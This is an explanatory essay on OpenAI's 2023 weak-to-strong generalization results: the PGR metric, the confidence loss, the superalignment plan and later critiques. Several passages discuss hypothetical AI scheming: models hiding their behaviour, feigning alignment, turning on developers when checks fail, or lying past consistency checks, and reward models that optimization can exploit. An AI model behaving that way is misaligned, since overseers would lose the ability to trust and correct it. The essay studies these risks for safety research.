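# Optimistic and pessimistic readings of the 2023 weak-to-strong generalization results

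## The 2023 experiment and how it was scored

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a large AI model trained on the answers of a smaller, less capable model can become more accurate than the smaller one. OpenAI's Superalignment team reported it for language models in December 2023. The team offered it as a way to start studying how people might supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem that OpenAI calls superalignment and that nobody could yet study directly. The large models beat the small ones but were usually less accurate than they would have been if trained on correct answers. Whether this is good news depends partly on whether one looks at the gain or the shortfall, and partly on how much a pair of language models resembles a person supervising a superhuman machine.

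### The supervision problem

In 2023 the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

All of this depends on raters who can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when raters cannot. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater can reliably check whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Developers could still train a reward model on ratings of simpler work, but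 they would not know how it behaves on the million lines.

One family of responses, scalable oversight, aims to improve the supervision, for example by having AI systems critique or debate an answer before a human judges it. Burns and colleagues instead assume the supervision is poor and ask how far a model can generalize beyond it. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

### A small model in the human's place

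The researchers could not directly test how well humans supervise a superhuman model, because no such model existed. Burns and colleagues say earlier alignment research had either approached the problem through theory and toy cases or studied people supervising the models of the day, where the difficulty of supervising a more capable system does not yet arise. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes humans as "weak supervisors" relative to superhuman models. By analogy, the researchers used a weak model in place of the human and a stronger model in place of the superhuman system.

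For any task with a dataset and a way of scoring answers, the experiment has three steps:

1. Take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it (that is, train it further on one narrow task) using correct labels. This is the *weak supervisor*. Have it predict the answers for a fresh set of examples. Those predictions, mistakes included, are the *weak labels*.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the *strong student*.
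3. Fine-tune another copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its performance is the *strong ceiling*.

In the first step, the supervisor labels fresh examples because on its training examples it could partly repeat correct answers it had already seen, which would make it look more competent than it is. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept questions that share a premise or a passage in the same half to prevent information from leaking between the halves.

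The baseline throughout is *naive fine-tuning*, which trains the student on the weak labels without correcting for their errors. The best-known addition to it is the *confidence loss*, a training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels.

A student trained this way could outperform its supervisor if it already has the abilities the task requires. The training objective alone gives no reason to expect this, since a student that reproduced the supervisor's answers perfectly would reproduce the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to generate complicated code should "intuitively" also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which task is wanted, and the student can use abilities it already has. This is called *elicitation*, as opposed to teaching. The argument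 relies heavily on intuition, and much of the later dispute is about whether the student has the ability and whether weak supervision can elicit it.

The design also works with any pair of models and on any task that has correct answers, and it needs no human participants, so a researcher can run many variants quickly. This is probably much of the reason others have adopted it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for instance, uses the same three steps and the same score.

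### Performance gap recovered

That score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The denominator is how much the student would have improved on its supervisor if every label had been correct, and the numerator is how much it improved when trained on the supervisor's labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

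PGR does not show the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so a student can have a higher PGR with a much smaller gain in accuracy. Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. Now suppose the supervisor scores 86%, the student 87.6% and the ceiling model 88%. The student gained 1.6 points out of a possible 2, so the PGR is 0.8. On a thousand questions, the second student answers 16 more correctly than its supervisor, compared with 150 more for the first.

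This is not just a contrived worry. In a side experiment with photographs, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise classifiers built on two newer vision models from a family called DINO. The student with the smaller improvement got the higher PGR, because its ceiling was lower:

| Case | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
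| Invented, wide gap | 60 | 75 | 90 | 15 | 0.50 |
| Invented, narrow gap | 86 | 87.6 | 88 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet supervising DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| AlexNet supervising DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 0.42 |

The student in the last row is the best model to use, but it also fell furthest below its ceiling, by 10.7 points, for lack of good labels.

PGR means little when the supervisor and the ceiling perform almost equally well. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, adapted PGR to the problem of reading correct answers from the internal activations of models that had learned to give wrong ones. On one of their datasets, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64 (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the PGRs of their various methods ranged from 5.38 down to −23.80. They flag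 these values as noise. They also average the raw performances before taking the ratio, which keeps one tiny denominator from dominating the average.

Reward models can produce the same effect. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, applied the three-model design to several public preference datasets and got PGRs of 1,537.5% in one case and −1,315.4% in another. A student can recover fifteen times the available gap only if that gap is very small. Le and colleagues sensibly also report the raw gain in percentage points.

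A negative PGR can be a real result rather than an artefact, because nothing in the design guarantees that a strong student will improve on its labels. If the ceiling is clearly above the supervisor, a negative PGR means that the student did worse than the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) documents this for image recognition, where the student fell below its supervisor in 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

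PGR is still a reasonable measure. A gain of five points closes the whole gap when five were available, but only a sixth of it when thirty were, and without a common scale it would be hard to compare a chess task with a reading test. Burns and colleagues also plot accuracy beside PGR for their main results, so readers can see how wide each gap was. Quoting PGR by itself is a problem because it leaves out that information.

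Burns and colleagues say that the ceiling should intuitively correspond to everything the strong model knows about the task, but they measure it as the model's performance after one particular course of fine-tuning on correct labels. If that training fails to bring out some of the model's ability, the true gap is wider than the measured one, and the PGR overstates how much of it the student recovered.

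### The models and the tasks

All the language models were base models from the GPT-4 family, pretrained on text but not trained as assistants. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. None was the model publicly known as GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level supervisor" in the paper is a small model from the GPT-4 family, not GPT-2 itself.

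The researchers ran the experiment in three settings.

The first was a collection of 22 standard language datasets, covering areas such as ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and logical inference between sentences. The researchers turned every dataset into a yes-or-no task. For example, they split each multiple-choice question into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to be judged right or wrong. They balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%, which means a supervisor with 60% accuracy is only ten points above chance. For these tasks, the weak labels were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so they gave the student information about the supervisor's confidence.

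The second setting used chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The model receives the moves that led to a position and has to produce the best next move. This is a generative task, with many possible answers instead of two. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 with its most likely move for each. The researchers tested on 5,000 more.

The third setting was the preference data that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Given a conversation and two candidate replies, the model predicts which one the human rater preferred. This setting is the closest of the three to actual alignment practice, though Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant against it. The correct label is whichever reply the human rater chose, so the ceiling measures agreement with human raters, whose judgement the superalignment problem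 puts in doubt.

OpenAI released code for running experiments of this kind. But the preference data are proprietary and the base models were never public, so outside researchers have had to repeat the work with other models.

### Held-out tasks and correct labels

In the situation the experiment simulates, people rely on weak labels because nobody can produce correct ones. Burns and colleagues still needed correct labels to train the ceiling model and to measure the student's performance. More questionably, they also checked the student against correct labels "many times" while developing their methods, as they say in a footnote.

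A researcher who tries many methods and keeps those that score well against the right answers will pick some that were merely lucky on those tasks. A future supervisor also would not have the right answers to choose with. To limit these problems, the researchers kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks out of the development process. According to their appendix, they tuned training settings on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets, which would leave more than half untouched. They decided when to stop training a student on a language task by its accuracy on weak labels, which a real supervisor could also do.

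These precautions seem reasonable. The worry applies mostly to the added methods, such as the confidence loss, where there was something to select, and much less to the basic finding that students outperform their supervisors under naive fine-tuning.

A larger reservation is that the experiment differs from the future problem in ways that may make its results misleading. Burns and colleagues call such a difference a *disanalogy* and name two. The first is *imitation saliency*: future models may copy human errors more easily than today's students copy a small model's errors. The second is *pretraining leakage*: the students' pretraining data already included human-level answers to similar tasks, which may have made elicitation artificially easy. Both would tend to make the 2023 results look better than they should.

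### Two verdicts in one paper

Burns and colleagues call their results "highly encouraging" because students outperformed supervisors in nearly every combination they tried, and simple additions to the training often widened the margin considerably. They write that, with much more progress, weak human supervision might produce superhuman reward models or safety classifiers, which developers could then use to align superhuman systems.

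In the same list of findings, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concludes that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work", because a gap remained between the student's performance and the ceiling, especially on the ChatGPT preference data. The paper adds that none of its methods works consistently in all settings, and it does not recommend deploying any of them.

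The wording of the second verdict varies slightly. The abstract uses "may scale poorly", the list of findings uses "will likely", and OpenAI's announcement uses "could". Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) changed "will likely" to "may" in the peer-reviewed version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. This change is weak evidence that they had softened their view, since both versions also state that the results suggest naive human-level supervision "will be insufficient" for superhuman models and that qualitatively new techniques are needed.

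An optimist and a pessimist can each quote the paper accurately. Its two conclusions are compatible, because the pessimistic one is about supervision as developers practised it in 2023 and the optimistic one is about how much room there is to improve on it.

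## First readings, and the alignment plan behind them

OpenAI published the paper on 14 December 2023. Over the next few months, the most hopeful comments about the result came mostly from the researchers who had produced it. They were hopeful mainly about the research method and had more reservations about the numerical results.

### How OpenAI presented the result

The announcement's opening summary is more optimistic than its results section. In the summary, Burns and colleagues write that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", which they explain as close to GPT-3.5-level performance. Only in the results do they say that the student typically performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks with the confidence loss, and that the method still fails on ChatGPT preference data.

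OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman AI. University labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could get up to $2 million, and one-year graduate fellowships were worth $150,000, according to an MIT Technology Review article that AIPressRoom reposted as *Now we know what OpenAI's superalignment team has been up to*. In a talk that OpenAI posted in February 2024, Burns mentioned many thousands of applications.

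Collin Burns, the paper's first author, had already previewed the work in a talk during the week of its release. He said there were "signs of life" but that the problem was "definitely not solved by default", and that good generalization on the tasks most relevant to alignment was a totally open problem. He was excited that alignment now felt "more like a normal ML problem than probably ever before". A researcher could propose a method, run it the same week and see whether the score went up. He expected many ideas from neighbouring fields, such as research on making models robust, to carry over with little effort.

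It is reasonable to be excited about this, but its value depends on how closely the experiment resembles the real problem. A field can make fast progress on a benchmark that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Burns seems to have been aware of this risk, since the first item on his list of needed work was experiments that resemble the future problem more closely.

In the February talk, which he gave with his co-author Pavel Izmailov, Burns compared the project to the early days of RLHF. OpenAI's alignment team had helped develop that technique in 2017, and a few years later it was essential to the company's products. Burns and Izmailov also restated the paper's warning about RLHF, so the part of its history they hoped to repeat was the path from early research to a working method. They did not claim to have the method yet.

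### Readers outside OpenAI

MIT Technology Review was less enthusiastic, writing that the paper "heralds no big breakthrough" and might be a small step. Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue* quotes the passage.

Thilo Hagendorff, an alignment researcher at the University of Stuttgart, gave the magazine the most specific early criticism from a named researcher outside OpenAI. In the article that AIPressRoom reposted, he calls the idea interesting but suspects that GPT-2 is too weak to be a useful teacher, because it gives nonsensical answers to anything slightly complex. He would have preferred GPT-3. He also objects that the approach does not deal with a superintelligence that hides its true behaviour and pretends to be aligned, and asks how alignment could work when a model has abilities that researchers do not know about. He adds that shortcomings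 are easy to point out, and applauds OpenAI for moving from speculation to experiment.

His objection about GPT-2 is the weaker of the two, because the supervisor was not GPT-2 itself and the researchers varied its size. Burns and Izmailov describe "pretty good looking results" when the gap between supervisor and student was moderate, as with a GPT-3-level model supervising a GPT-3.5-level one. The objection about hidden behaviour is much harder to answer, because nothing in the experiment gave the student a reason to hide anything.

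The same article shows how easily the score can be misread. It reports that the student outperformed its teacher by 20% to 70% on the language tasks. Izmailov put the GPT-2-level supervisor's accuracy at about 62%, and a 70% improvement would bring that to about 105%. The magazine probably mistook shares of the gap recovered for gains in performance.

Reviewers evidently thought well of the work, which Burns and colleagues presented as an oral paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. Their approval is good evidence that the experiment was interesting and competently done, but little evidence about whether it will help align a superhuman system.

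### The plan in Appendix G

How much the result matters depends on what OpenAI wanted to use it for. The team's founding announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set a goal of solving the problem within four years and promised 20% of the computing power that the company had secured by then. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, did not expect people to align a superintelligence directly. They wanted to align one model that could do alignment research and let it take over the work. Burns and colleagues adopt this plan in Appendix G of the paper, in four steps:

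1. Once a model is capable enough to automate machine-learning research, including alignment research, make it the goal to align that model well enough to do the research safely and productively.
2. Align it with the most scalable techniques available. These might include RLHF, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization.
3. Validate the result with the best available tests, such as deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and inspection of the model's internal workings.
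4. Spend a large amount of computing power on having the model research how to align vastly smarter systems, and continue from there to still more capable ones.

Weak-to-strong generalization belongs to step 2, so humans do not have to use it to supervise a superintelligence directly. This makes the plan more modest than the word "superalignment" suggests. However, Burns and colleagues expect the first model aligned this way to be superhuman in important respects already, so the technique must still work when the model is more capable than its supervisors in those respects.

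In the July 2023 AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike divided the automated researcher's work into two kinds. One is ordinary engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other includes deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or how to better understand models' internals. People can probably check the engineering fairly well. They will find it much harder to tell whether a research direction is sound, and a subtly misaligned automated researcher could do the most damage there.

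To align the model, developers would elicit particular judgements from it. Burns and colleagues list as candidates whether a behaviour endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a behaviour faithfully follows an instruction and whether code is secure. To elicit honesty, for example, people would label statements they can judge, with some errors, and train the model on those labels. The hope is that the model would learn to report what it believes to be true, even on questions nobody else can answer.

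Developers could then use the elicited judgement in two ways. They could make it into a reward model and train another system against it, which requires the judgement to stay accurate when that system searches for outputs that score well. Or they could keep it as an "oracle" that people question by hand. An oracle can be less robust, because no system is being trained against it, and it might still help researchers find a better solution.

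Some listeners thought the plan was for people to align a small model, which would then pass its good values on to a larger one. When an audience member described it this way in February 2024, Burns answered that he thought of humans as the eventual weak supervisors. The small model in the experiment stands in for them, so the experiment needs to show that a supervisor can communicate what it wants to a more capable system, not that good values pass from one model to another.

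### What the plan assumes

Besides the two disanalogies, Burns and colleagues list six assumptions that would have to be true for the alignment plan to work. They call the list non-exhaustive and say they do not think the assumptions are necessarily valid by default.

- Pretrained base models will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so will not deceive their trainers.
- The concepts that developers elicit will stand up to optimization, or alignment will need so little optimization that it does not matter.
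- Some concept sufficient for alignment, such as honesty, will be natural to the future model, which will extend it to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does.
- Progress will be gradual enough that somewhat superhuman models exist for long enough to finish the alignment work before superintelligence arrives.
- Moderately superhuman models will be enough to solve alignment. The gap to bridge might be at most four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better methods.
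- Nobody will have to settle hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning the automated researcher well enough to avoid egregious catastrophe.

The 2023 experiments bear on only some of these. They provide no evidence about the pace of AI progress, for instance. Their evidence on whether concepts are natural enough to elicit is mixed, since the results were worst on human preferences, the task closest to alignment. In the February talk, Burns said that he and his colleagues did not really understand why.

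The assumption about optimization had no direct support. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still give high scores to some bad ones. Training an assistant to score as highly as possible tends to produce those bad responses, so its score rises while its behaviour gets worse. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a newsletter post published six days after the paper, Leike (2023) himself raised this as an important question that the team had not yet studied. So even a PGR of 1 on the ChatGPT preference data would not have shown that the resulting reward model was safe to train against.

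Leike wants to align models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, measured in effective pretraining compute, and he places superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude beyond it. He reasons that even if naive weak-to-strong generalization covers only one of the four, the fact that judging work is easier than doing it should cover at least one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would then have to cover the remaining one or two. He had some data on judging from experiments with InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI assistant, where the team had found a difference of roughly two to three orders of magnitude between the level at which its human workers could write responses and the level at which they could evaluate them.

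Leike calls the figure of four "more of a rough educated guess" than a prediction, and the calculation is mainly useful for showing how little he needed the 2023 technique to do. The experiment's models spanned seven orders of magnitude, so the gap he wanted to bridge was well within the range the team had studied.

He also gives a good reason to think that four might be too few, which is that models have uneven skills. GPT-4 could beat any human at trivia but would lose to most educated people at arithmetic. By the time a model outperforms human alignment researchers at every relevant task, including those it is worst at, it will probably be far ahead of them at many others. Its supervisors would then be facing a system that is moderately superhuman only at the tasks it does worst.

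### Whether the automated researcher must do philosophy

The assumption about human values drew an objection soon after publication. Perhaps people can align the automated researcher without settling what is ultimately good, but the researcher will probably have to settle that question, or one close to it, in its work. Eliciting good philosophy from a model would be an especially hard case of weak-to-strong generalization, and it is unclear how anyone would know whether it had worked.

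One reply is that the researcher might never face the hard questions if people give it only uncontroversial problems, such as extending healthy life or making money, and do not ask it to remake the world.

This reply defends a different plan from the one Burns and colleagues propose. In their step 4, the researcher works on aligning "arbitrarily more capable systems", and somebody has to decide what those systems should be aligned to. A developer who stops at life extension has not carried out that step. A better defence would be that the researcher could build successors that follow instructions, leaving people as long as they need to work on the philosophy. But this relies on "following an instruction" having a clear meaning when the person giving it does not understand most of the consequences, and working out that meaning requires some of the same philosophy.

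The strongest part of the objection seems to be that answers would be hard to check. The 2023 experiments scored the student against correct labels, but philosophy has few agreed answers to use in such a test. If a model's ethical views came to differ from those of its human supervisors, the cause might be weak-to-strong generalization or error, and researchers could not use accuracy scores to distinguish the two. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the last step of the plan to follow from the earlier ones, though it doesn't count against aligning a first researcher for engineering work.

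### Combining it with scalable oversight

More surprisingly, Leike's post expresses a reservation about using the technique on tasks that nobody can evaluate. He calls this a "leap of faith on generalization", because developers may have plenty of evidence from other settings but cannot check the case in front of them. A superhuman model would probably understand this too, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn on its developers. Leike says of this leap, "personally I am not a fan". He was one of the team's two leaders, and he did not want to rely on weak-to-strong generalization in the way most of its critics assumed.

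He preferred to combine it with scalable oversight. For example, people could rate responses with help from an AI assistant, and a strong reward model could then generalize from those better ratings. The same would work for human verdicts on debates between AI systems. Developers could also use the technique only as a check, by training their main model with scalable oversight and then scoring it with a separate reward model that had generalized from human labels. If the two disagreed, at least one of them would be flawed.

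Leike treats this as one of many consistency checks. A model's answers should agree with its answers to the same question asked differently, with its own criticisms of its work, with what researchers can see of its internal workings, and with copies of itself trained by weak-to-strong methods. Each added check makes consistent lying harder, and developers need enough checks to make it too hard for their best model. This sounds plausible for a moderately superhuman model. But developers will need more or better checks as models improve, and the post gives no way to measure how capable a model would have to be to lie and still pass a given set.

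Ansh Radhakrishnan reached a similar position from outside OpenAI in a forum post, *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, written with substantial help from Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger. He argues that the two approaches address the same problem, training models well where people have trouble judging the answers, and that researchers should combine them freely. He also argues that anyone who proposes a method from one approach should compare it with the best method from the other. In one of his hybrids, a human divides a task among several copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the whole arrangement. Adding noise to the labels might keep the stronger model from simply learning to simulate its teachers.

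He also explains why the two lines of research had stayed separate. Debate and critique need a weak model that can at least follow instructions, and in 2023 only the best models could do this well enough. Generalization experiments are most interesting when the gap between the weak and strong models is wide, which requires a supervisor too weak to take part in a debate.

Radhakrishnan thinks it is fairly simple to compare methods directly on models that are not working against their overseers. Researchers take a subject that has correct answers, keep those answers from the overseers and see which method gets the best performance. For models that are *scheming*, meaning that they deliberately undermine oversight, he proposes having one team prepare hostile versions of the model while another tries to keep its method working. He suspects this test would be too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods,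 but he finds it unclear how anyone could gain much confidence that these methods work on scheming models. One commenter on the post expected that no weak-to-strong method could pass such a test, but that some scalable oversight methods would.

The post's most original suggestion, which might avoid much of the difficulty, is to train a model on hard subjects that people can supervise well and hope that it applies the same standards to alignment research. Designing secure cryptography, for example, may be as hard as alignment research, but people may be better at judging it simply because they have worked on it for longer. Radhakrishnan expects generalizing from one hard subject to another to be easier than generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones. But a scheming model could probably tell the two subjects apart and behave well only in the one where people can check its work.

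The combination has since had at least one direct test. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li tried to combine the strengths of the two approaches and concluded that debate helps. This supports Leike and Radhakrishnan's claim, made without data, that the methods are complementary.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, before it could finish the original plan. Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers had already left the company, as *What is superalignment?* recounts. Leike co-wrote a 2026 study from Anthropic, another AI developer, with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concludes that automating this kind of research is "already practical". The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that only 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on this research direction.

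### Four separate disagreements

Readers who call the 2023 result promising or discouraging are often answering different questions.

One objection to the analogy is that the experiment models a procedure no sensible developer would use. If a superhuman system offered a choice between two actions and the human raters understood neither, their ratings would be close to random, and developers would presumably stop collecting them. Developers could instead train the model to follow instructions on tasks that people can check, then tell it in plain words to do a good job and hurt nobody. But this alternative also relies on generalization, from tasks that people can judge to tasks that they cannot. Burns and colleagues call this "easy-to-hard generalization" and treat it as another version of their problem. The objection does show that future supervision may be accurate on easy cases and missing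 on hard ones, which is a different pattern from labels that contain errors throughout.

Imitation also fits the analogy awkwardly. A student that copies its supervisor has failed in the experiment, but people would like an aligned model to copy what they value while ignoring their mistakes about how to get it. A single label of right or wrong does not separate people's values from those mistakes.

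Whether the recovered share is large depends partly on what one expected. Burns told his audience that he had conflicting intuitions beforehand about whether the student would improve on its labels or imitate them. Any gain will impress someone who expected pure imitation, but it will be less impressive to someone who thinks, as one listener suggested, that the base model could already do the tasks when prompted. It also depends on the use. If a supervisor catches 60% of dangerous outputs and a ceiling model catches 95%, a student with a PGR of 0.8 would catch 88%. The student would close most of the gap but still let through 12 of every 100 dangerous outputs, compared with 5 for the ceiling model.

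People can agree about the size of the gap and still disagree about whether better methods will close it. Burns pointed to how much a very simple change in training had achieved on language tasks. A pessimist can point out that neither the confidence loss nor the use of intermediate models helped with human preferences. A commenter on Radhakrishnan's post suggested letting the student request labels for new test cases. When the intended behavior was unclear, the student would devise cases that would clarify it and were simple enough for the supervisor to label correctly. The 2023 experiments gave the student a fixed set of labels, so they do not show how much this would help.

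The last disagreement is about whether elicitation would be enough for alignment even if it worked. Burns thinks it could be, at least for honesty, because a model that is actively lying should know that it is lying, so developers only have to get it to report something it already knows. It is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. An audience member at the earlier talk asked how anyone would know, without correct labels, that a model had generalized as its supervisors intended. Burns suggested checking whether the training data are consistent with several generalizations that make very different predictions, in which case developers should not trust the one they got, but he conceded that there was no obvious answer. The check would also do little to detect a model that understands the intended generalization and follows it only while people can check its behavior.

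## Language tasks: how much of the gap was recovered

The optimistic reading relies mainly on the 22 language datasets. Burns and colleagues report that naive fine-tuning gave a median performance gap recovered (PGR) above 20% across these datasets, even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. The median was often above 50% for the largest students.

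The trend with size is also encouraging. PGR rose when the supervisor got larger, as expected, but it also rose when only the student did. An optimist would want this second trend because future developers will have increasingly large models and the same human supervisors.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about how much of the gap is recovered when the smallest model supervises the largest. In the introduction, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. In the results section, they put the median for the smallest supervisor and largest student at about 25%, and an appendix gives an average of around 20% for the subset of tasks it discusses. The introduction may refer to a somewhat larger supervisor. Either way, 25% is the safer baseline for judging the confidence loss, because the paper directly compares the confidence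 loss results with that figure.

### The confidence loss, step by step

Naive fine-tuning penalizes the student for every departure from the weak labels, including departures where the student is right. The confidence loss weakens this penalty by adding a second target, which is the student's own answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, h)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student assigns to "yes", $w$ is the probability in the weak label, and $h$ is the student's prediction "hardened" into a 1 or 0. Cross-entropy (CE) measures the mismatch between a prediction and a target, and is lowest when the two are equal. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts.

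Training works through the data in batches of 32 questions:

1. The student assigns a probability to each question in the batch.
2. The training program sets a threshold so that exactly half of those probabilities are above it. It hardens these to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. It computes the loss and adjusts the student to reduce it.
4. Over the first 20% of training, it raises $\alpha$ steadily from 0 to its maximum, which is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

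Presumably $\alpha$ rises gradually at the start because the student's first predictions are not yet answers to the task. If $\alpha$ were high from the beginning, training would reinforce guesses.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is yes. The student gives yes a probability of 0.9, but the weak label is 0.3, which points to no. Naive fine-tuning uses 0.3 as the target, which pushes the student towards the wrong answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the two terms are equivalent to a single target of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. The student becomes slightly less confident but still answers yes.

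The arithmetic does not depend on which model is right, so if the correct answer were no, the student would keep its mistake. The method relies on the student's own answers being better than the supervisor's, and a weight of 0.75 makes that reliance heavy. Even a weak label of 0, the most confident possible no, would leave a combined target of 0.75 in this example. The weak labels still matter because they guide early training and because a low label can push a question into the lower half of its batch, which flips the hardened answer.

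One would expect the confidence loss to help when the student is far more capable than the supervisor, and Burns and colleagues found that it did. It did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students and much better when the gap between student and supervisor was large. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many individual datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes.

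### Nearly 80% of the gap, but below GPT-3.5

In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues place the same student between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This is compatible with the 80% figure, though it sounds much less impressive. PGR measures the share of an accuracy gap that was recovered, while the comparison with GPT-3.5 is based on which smaller model would do equally well. Accuracy can rise quickly as models grow and then level off, so a small difference in accuracy near the top may correspond to a very large difference in compute.

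For example, if a supervisor has 62% accuracy (roughly Izmailov's figure for the GPT-2-level model) and GPT-4 trained on correct labels would reach 90% (an invented figure), a student with a PGR of 0.8 would score 84.4%. If a far smaller model trained on correct labels also scores about 84%, the student has recovered four-fifths of the gap but still performs like the smaller model, because GPT-4's advantage over that model lies in the last fifth.

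Optimists focus on how the student compares with its supervisor. Labels from a GPT-2-level model produced a student better than GPT-3 level, and if people could supervise stronger models in the same way, they would get judgements much better than their own. Most of the improvement came from adding one term, the confidence loss, to the training objective. In the invented example, a PGR of 25% gives a student with 69% accuracy, so the confidence loss would add about 15 points.

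A pessimist would compare the student with GPT-4. The developer has trained a very expensive model and ended up with a classifier no better than a cheap one. The questions it gets wrong may well include many of the hard ones that only the expensive model could answer. If the classifier is used to catch dangerous outputs from a model as capable as GPT-4, it will be less capable than the model it is checking.

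For alignment, the pessimist's comparison seems more relevant, since a judge has to keep up with the model it judges. But the optimist is right that such a large gain from such a simple change suggests the problem is tractable. The result is weaker evidence that weak supervision can already bring out most of what a strong model can do.

### What the method assumes and where it fails

The program hardens exactly half of the predictions in each batch to yes, which assumes that half of the correct answers are yes. This was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets, but it would not be true of most safety problems. If one output in a thousand is dangerous, the same rule would treat about half of all outputs as dangerous.

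Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and say that with unbalanced data the proportion should come from the weak model's predictions. That would work if the supervisor gets individual cases wrong but the overall proportion about right. A supervisor that consistently misses one kind of danger would get both wrong. Burns and colleagues found that balancing made little difference for most pairs and datasets but helped significantly in a few. Some simpler confidence losses they tried gave negative results when the data were badly unbalanced or when they did not rebalance. Balancing is also practical only when there are few possible answers, so it could not be applied directly to open-ended work such as writing code.

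The loss also depends on which questions share a batch. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) therefore kept α at only 0.2 with small batches, where the added term could make training unstable. With that setting, the loss slightly improved students from the public GPT-2 family on a harmlessness dataset.

Even on OpenAI's own language tasks, the loss helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Outsiders will find these failures hard to investigate because Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with random numbers for confidentiality. A reader can't tell, for example, whether a result comes from a dataset about ethics or one about film reviews.

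The confidence loss was also the most successful of many attempts. Appendix B of the paper lists others, most of which did not help:

- Burns and colleagues trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor (about 60% accurate) and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.
- Simpler penalties for probabilities near 0.5 looked useful when only a linear classifier was being trained on top of a frozen model. They generally did less well than the confidence loss in full fine-tuning.
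- A target made by multiplying the two models' probabilities beat naive fine-tuning on two tasks, but performed poorly next to the confidence loss.
- Several ways of limiting how far training changes the student brought no significant improvement. They included stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates.
- A loss designed for noisy labels did not help, and neither did adding random noise to the labels or training the student to answer rephrased questions consistently.

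The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so some may be worth trying again. Still, the list is weak evidence against Burns's expectation that ideas from neighbouring fields would carry over easily. Many techniques for noisy labels are designed for random errors. A small model's errors depend on the question, which makes them much harder to remove.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment on public models in *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). It used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. It trained them on 25 datasets, including OpenAI's 22. On four, every model was nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

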